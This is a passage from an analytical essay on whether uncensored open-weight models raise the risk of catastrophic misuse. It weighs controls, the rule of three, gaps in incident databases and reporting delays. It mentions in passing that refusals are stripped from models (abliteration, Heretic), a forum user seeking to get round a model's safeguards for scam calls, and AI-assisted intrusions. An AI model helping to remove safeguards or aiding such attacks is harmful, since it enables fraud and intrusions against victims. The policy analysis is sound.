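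Inconvenience may deter a lone amateur more than price does, but programs such as Ollama and services such as Abliteration.ai are quickly reducing that inconvenience.

### Defenders and the police

An attack can also fail at the last step because somebody stops it, and this plays a large role in Florêncio and Herley's model. A thief who has a customer's password must still get past all the bank's checks, and the bank may block a transfer to a stranger or a login from an unusual place. Florêncio and Herley cite reports that stolen banking credentials sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, which suggests that most buyers expect to fail.

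Ouagrham-Gormley writes that the threat of an inspection or a police operation has been enough to make weapons programmes stop work, move equipment and sometimes destroy documents and stocks, and she cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo. Such interruptions are especially damaging in biology because living organisms react badly to changes in their surroundings. Police activity did not, however, prevent Aum's sarin attack.

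The record contains some attempts that somebody stopped, such as the one that ended in an arrest at Windsor Castle, but it should contain many if defenders are the main limit on harm. In the BOSSAI case, poor tools seem to have limited the hackers' gains more than quick detection did. Investigators did not search the suspects' addresses until about seven months after the first alleged break-ins.

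Better models will help defenders as well as attackers, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its own break-in. The danger is that attackers will gain a temporary advantage, since they can use a new model immediately, while a hospital or a small company may take months to fix a known flaw. In October 2026 security firms had so much work that they turned victims away. When protection depends on skilled people responding to each incident, a large enough increase in attacks can overwhelm them even if none is new or clever.

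### Where controls would do most good

If few people want to cause mass harm, the most useful controls are those that identify and dissuade them. No provider can report someone who runs an uncensored model at home, so family members, colleagues and ordinary police work would matter more than any rule about models.

If attackers can use other sources just as well, strengthening the refusals of one open model will achieve little. Providers would also need to make closed models harder to misuse, and regulators should ask what a new release adds to what is already available. *AI safety is not a model property* recommends that red teams, who test models by trying to misuse them, give defenders early warning of new kinds of attack. It proposes that independent groups do this testing, because a developer has little reason to discover that its own product can be used as a powerful weapon.

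Where open models have been safe because they are weak, the decision to publish the weights is the last good opportunity for control. Developers should test a model after removing its refusals and teaching it relevant skills, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the results are alarming, they can withhold the weights or train a new version on filtered data, but better refusals would not be enough because users can remove them.

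If skill and materials are the barrier, governments should protect it directly. Ouagrham-Gormley recommends helping more countries to enforce export controls. These controls force a secret programme to combine equipment from different suppliers, and the equipment may not work together. She also wants the Biological Weapons Convention to include on-site inspections. She is wary of regulating AI based on worst cases and would rather watch how scientists use it in real laboratories. That is sensible, but studies should include trained people trying to overcome difficult steps, since they are the most likely to benefit from AI.

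Because large models are expensive to run, misuse could be limited through the companies that rent out computers or sell access to uncensored models. These companies can check customers' identities, keep records and close accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This would be a useful control on the largest models for now, but it will cover less as ordinary computers become able to run stronger models.

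In financial crime, the strongest case is for controls on payments. Florêncio and Herley suggest that a bank may gain more from better fraud detection than from teaching customers to avoid each new trick, because detection protects both careless and careful customers. Exchanges could apply the same idea by delaying unusually large cryptocurrency withdrawals. Controls on payments and laboratory materials also work no matter which model an attacker has used, even if it is one of the thousands of uncensored models that nobody can recall.

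## How much the absence of a catastrophe proves

No catastrophe has been traced to an uncensored model in roughly three years. That is some evidence about how dangerous these models are, but three years is a short time to watch for a rare event. Doctors face the same problem when a new drug or operation has not yet harmed anyone.

### The rule of three

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the usual method in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch and colleagues (1995) later explained it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If an operation carries a risk p of some disaster, the chance of n operations in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. The higher the risk, the less likely a clean run. The method looks for the risk at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

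(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch and colleagues applied this calculation, called the rule of three, to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the largest series and 12 in 100 in the smallest.

The same reasoning applies to years. If catastrophes happen at random at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance of none in n years is e^(−rn), which falls to 0.05 when r is about 3/n. Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only rates above about one a year. The best-known warnings of 2023 did not predict catastrophes that often.

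An upper limit is also a poor estimate of the actual risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so by the rule of three its risk could be as high as 1.8 per cent. But the old agent harmed 0.15 per cent of patients, and a doctor who expected the new one to be about as safe would then put its risk at about 0.02 per cent. With so little data, the estimate depends mostly on what the doctor believed beforehand.

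Uncensored models have no older counterpart whose record could supply a starting estimate of the risk. Someone who starts from the history of biological attacks by terrorists, which are extremely rare, will expect few catastrophes, while someone who starts from large cryptocurrency thefts will expect more. Three years without a catastrophe are not enough to bring them to agree.

Winkler and colleagues also show that using the upper limit "to be on the safe side" can backfire. A screening programme had tested about 13,000 newborns without a false alarm when Smith's daughter tested positive for a rare disorder. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8 per cent when the rule-of-three limit was used as the false-alarm rate, but 5.3 per cent with the team's best estimate of that rate. Similarly, anyone who assumes that attackers using AI would cause a catastrophe every year if nobody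 stopped them will give too much credit to whatever defences were in place during the quiet years.

### Comparing possible rates

Comparing how well different rates would have predicted the quiet years is more informative. The table shows this comparison for all three years and for six months only.

| Catastrophes expected | Chance of three quiet years | Chance of six quiet months |
|---|---|---|
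| One a year | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| One in ten years | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| One in fifty years | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Three years without a catastrophe are about 19 times as likely if the average rate is one every fifty years as if it is one a year, but only 1.3 times as likely as if it is one every ten years. Someone who began by thinking these three rates equally likely should now give one a year a probability of about 3 per cent, one every ten years 43 per cent, and one every fifty years 54 per cent. The three years almost rule out the highest rate but are only weak evidence for the lowest rate over the middle one, and a catastrophe every ten years would be a very serious danger. It would take about 37 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the lowest rate over the middle one by 19 to 1.

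These figures assume a constant rate, which is unrealistic. Testers first reported an open model taking over a simulated company network in July 2026. If open models became dangerous only six months ago, the years before that are irrelevant, because everyone would have expected no catastrophe then. The ratio favoring a rate of one catastrophe every fifty years over one a year then falls from 19 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

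The danger may instead have grown gradually. If the expected rate of catastrophes doubled every year and has only now reached one a year, the chance of three years without one was about 0.28. If the rate grew in the same way but has only reached one every fifty years, three years without a catastrophe were about 3.4 times as likely. In biology, it is unclear whether the dangerous period has begun.

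### Which harms leave a record

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any study that found no harm how many patients the researchers followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The calculations above deal only with numbers and time. *Missing data as data* shows why thoroughness matters. If 99 per cent of a city's residents say they have had no burglary, burglary there is rare, but if only 10 per cent say so and the rest do not answer, it may be common. Most of the data on uncensored models is missing too, because in most intrusions nobody has established which model, if any, the attackers used.

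Nobody would overlook a catastrophe, but investigators might never discover a model's part in it. If they could trace only half of such cases to the model, the 19 to 1 ratio would fall to about 4 to 1. But few catastrophes have causes that are still unclear, which limits how many cases could be hidden and how large this correction should be.

The conclusion that catastrophes are rare is not firm, because a single investigation could reverse it. If investigators traced the Binance theft to an uncensored model, there would be one catastrophe in three years instead of none. The chance of exactly one in that time is 0.15 if catastrophes happen once a year on average and 0.06 if they happen once in fifty years, so the evidence would then favour the higher rate by about 2.6 to 1.

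Smaller harms are much harder to see. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six stages between a harm and its entry in a public database:

1. Somebody detects the harm.
2. Somebody recognises that an AI system contributed to it.
3. Somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
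5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The losses multiply. If half of all cases passed each stage, an invented figure, the database would hold one case in 64.

Fraud committed with an uncensored model would usually not be traced to the model. WXXI News describes a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another member who recommended Heretic. If the first member took the advice, the victims may know they lost money, but they cannot tell that an uncensored model helped. The same is true of harassment and small intrusions.

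Encouragement from a model may leave even less evidence. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counter-terrorism research centre, told NPR that some abliterated models give cheerful replies to a plan to build a bomb. When this happens on a private computer, other people will probably learn of it only if the police seize the machine.

Small harms should be far more frequent than catastrophes, so a few months of good data on small harms would test the warnings better than years without a catastrophe. But small harms are also the ones that existing records cover worst.

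### What incident databases collect

Two public databases try to record harm from AI of every kind. Mengesha and colleagues report that in spring 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. Volunteers submit news articles and other documents, and human editors check them. Just 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The other database, a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), held 9,218 incidents. It uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news service.

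The larger total is partly due to this method. The monitor groups articles over four days, so a later article about the same event can become a new incident. It also records general news stories as events. For example, the entry *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* lists several groups' use of chatbots as a single incident that led to deaths. The entry's explanation, which was written by software, does not distinguish ordinary chatbots from uncensored models. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained.

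Both databases depend heavily on the English-language press, and volunteers submit only a small fraction of what the press reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which uses the AI Incident Database, warns that totals from such databases usually reflect how people report more than how often harm occurs. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), news-based databases also over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries. Journalists have much less reason to write about an uncensored model published by an anonymous account than about ChatGPT.

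Incident databases also tend to miss harm that builds up slowly. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) explains that they define an incident as a single event, so a harm with no clear beginning seldom appears in them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says the databases probably miss much emotional dependence and subtle persuasion for this reason.

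The self-harm study by Mengesha and colleagues gives an idea of how many cases incident databases miss. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal American users or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, while their estimate, based mainly on figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, was about 2.4 million conversations. That estimate is rough, and it counts bad answers, most of which may not have led to an injury. But even if it is a hundred times too high, the database had only two entries for about 24,000 conversations.

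This estimate was possible only because a company could see its users' conversations and published statistics about them. No company can see the conversations people have with an uncensored model running on thousands of private machines. Even with closed models included, Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether cyberattacks or deepfake scams involving AI were becoming more harmful, because attackers do not disclose which tools they use and nobody reports failed attacks.

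Trends in the databases are no more reliable than the totals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, suggests that under-reporting may be growing because journalists lose interest in incidents as AI becomes routine. It also notes that companies' reports of misuse depend on how much they invest in detecting it. If reported misuse of closed models rises, that may be partly because their providers are putting more effort into detection.

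According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators tell companies in their guidance not to use voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Such reports can reveal that a drug has a side effect, but nobody knows how many cases went unreported. Similarly, AI incident databases can reveal that a type of harm occurs, but not how common it is.

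New incident-reporting laws will help only a little. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act require a handful of leading developers to report the most serious incidents, but not to publish the reports. Neither law requires a person who abliterates a model at home to report anything.

### What scans of the internet can see

Researchers can look for the computers that run open models instead of waiting for reports. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for machines running Ollama. They found 152,137 addresses in total, and the number visible on a given day rose from 10,473 to 16,059 over the year.

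The scan recorded the names of the models on each machine but didn't send the models any prompts. The results can therefore be used to count machines that have a model with "abliterated" in its name, unless the owner has renamed it, but not to find out what anyone asked the model. The most common model was tiny, a 271-megabyte download, so many of these machines would be of little use to an attacker.

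The scan also misses most private use. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, and Xu and colleagues could not see machines behind a firewall. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. The visible machines are mostly those that somebody set up carelessly or left open on purpose, and a criminal who takes ordinary precautions will not be among them. Ollama also has no built-in password, so strangers can use an exposed machine, and misuse traced to it may not be its owner's doing.

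### How long cases take to become public

Even when investigators learn which model an attacker used, the public hears about it later. The cases described above give some idea of the delay.

| Case | When it happened | When a detailed account appeared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code attacks on 30 organisations | September 2025 | November 2025, from Anthropic | 2 months |
| Delhi car bombing | November 2025 | May 2026, in a charge sheet | 6 months |
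| BOSSAI | From April 2026 | November 2026, from Acronis | 7 months |
| Boko Haram's use of chatbots | 2023 and 2024 | July 2026, from interviews | At least 18 months |

Four cases are too few for an average. Typical delays are probably longer than those in the table, which cannot include cases that are still secret. The shortest delay was in a case where the provider could monitor its own model. Misuse of uncensored models takes longer to become known and often never does, so closed models look worse by comparison.

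A delay of six or seven months in public reporting is about as long as the time since open models passed the tests of July 2026, so attacks with those models may have happened without yet appearing in any public document. A catastrophe could not stay hidden that long, though its explanation could still be unpublished. The Binance theft, for example, was less than five weeks old at the start of December.

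### Two readings of the quiet years

One reading is that the years without a catastrophe are evidence against the warnings. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin come close to this view when they argue that fears of AI-enabled terrorism are often overstated. Narayanan and Kapoor had a different reason to expect no catastrophe, since they thought that refusals never hindered serious attackers. The case for this reading is stronger than the number of years alone suggests, because uncensored models have been easy to get throughout the period, people have downloaded them tens of millions of times, and investigators have also traced few smaller harms to them.

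On the other reading, the absence of a catastrophe proves little because capable open models are so recent. Lermen and colleagues, who worried mainly about future models, would probably take this view, as would Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism. The calculation for six months and the gaps in the record of smaller harms both support it.

Critics can reply that a warning can never be proved wrong if it moves to the next model whenever nothing happens, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, or from Kimi K3 to whatever follows. That complaint is fair when a warning names neither an ability nor a date. It is less fair to the papers of 2023, because most of them were about future models from the start. But open models now have some of the abilities those papers warned about, at least in hacking. By the same reasoning, the continued absence of a catastrophe has to count against the warnings in a way that its absence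 in 2024 did not.

Amodei's forecast about bioweapons was specific enough to test because it named both an ability and a time period. In the trials with models from 2025, written plans improved, but there was no clear gain in the laboratory.

For almost any crime committed with an uncensored model, optimists can say that the criminal would have managed without it. That may well be true of a particular case, such as BOSSAI. But if they give the same answer in every future case, no amount of harm could count against their claim that refusals do not matter.

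### What would count against each reading

The claim that uncensored models add little danger would be hard to maintain if investigators traced even one catastrophe to a model that had given the attackers help they could not easily have found elsewhere. Less dramatic evidence against it would be a change in who commits serious computer crime, for example if police kept finding uncensored models on the computers of people who had no earlier hacking skill but had broken into systems that used to require it.

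The cautious reading would be much weaker if there were still no catastrophe by the middle of 2029. Three years would then have passed since the tests of July 2026, and the odds against a rate of one catastrophe a year would be back at 19 to 1. This would count as evidence only if investigators had explained most of the very large attacks in the meantime. Hacking could be tested sooner, if the security firms that dealt with the intrusions of October 2026 pooled what they know about the attackers' tools. If they could identify the models used in a large share of cases and uncensored ones hardly appeared, that would be better evidence against the warnings than all the years without a catastrophe so far.

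People attempt biological attacks so rarely that several decades without one would be consistent with either a modest risk or a very small one. Trials that give trained people an uncensored model and a difficult but harmless laboratory task could show within months whether the model helps, but not whether anyone would use that help to kill.
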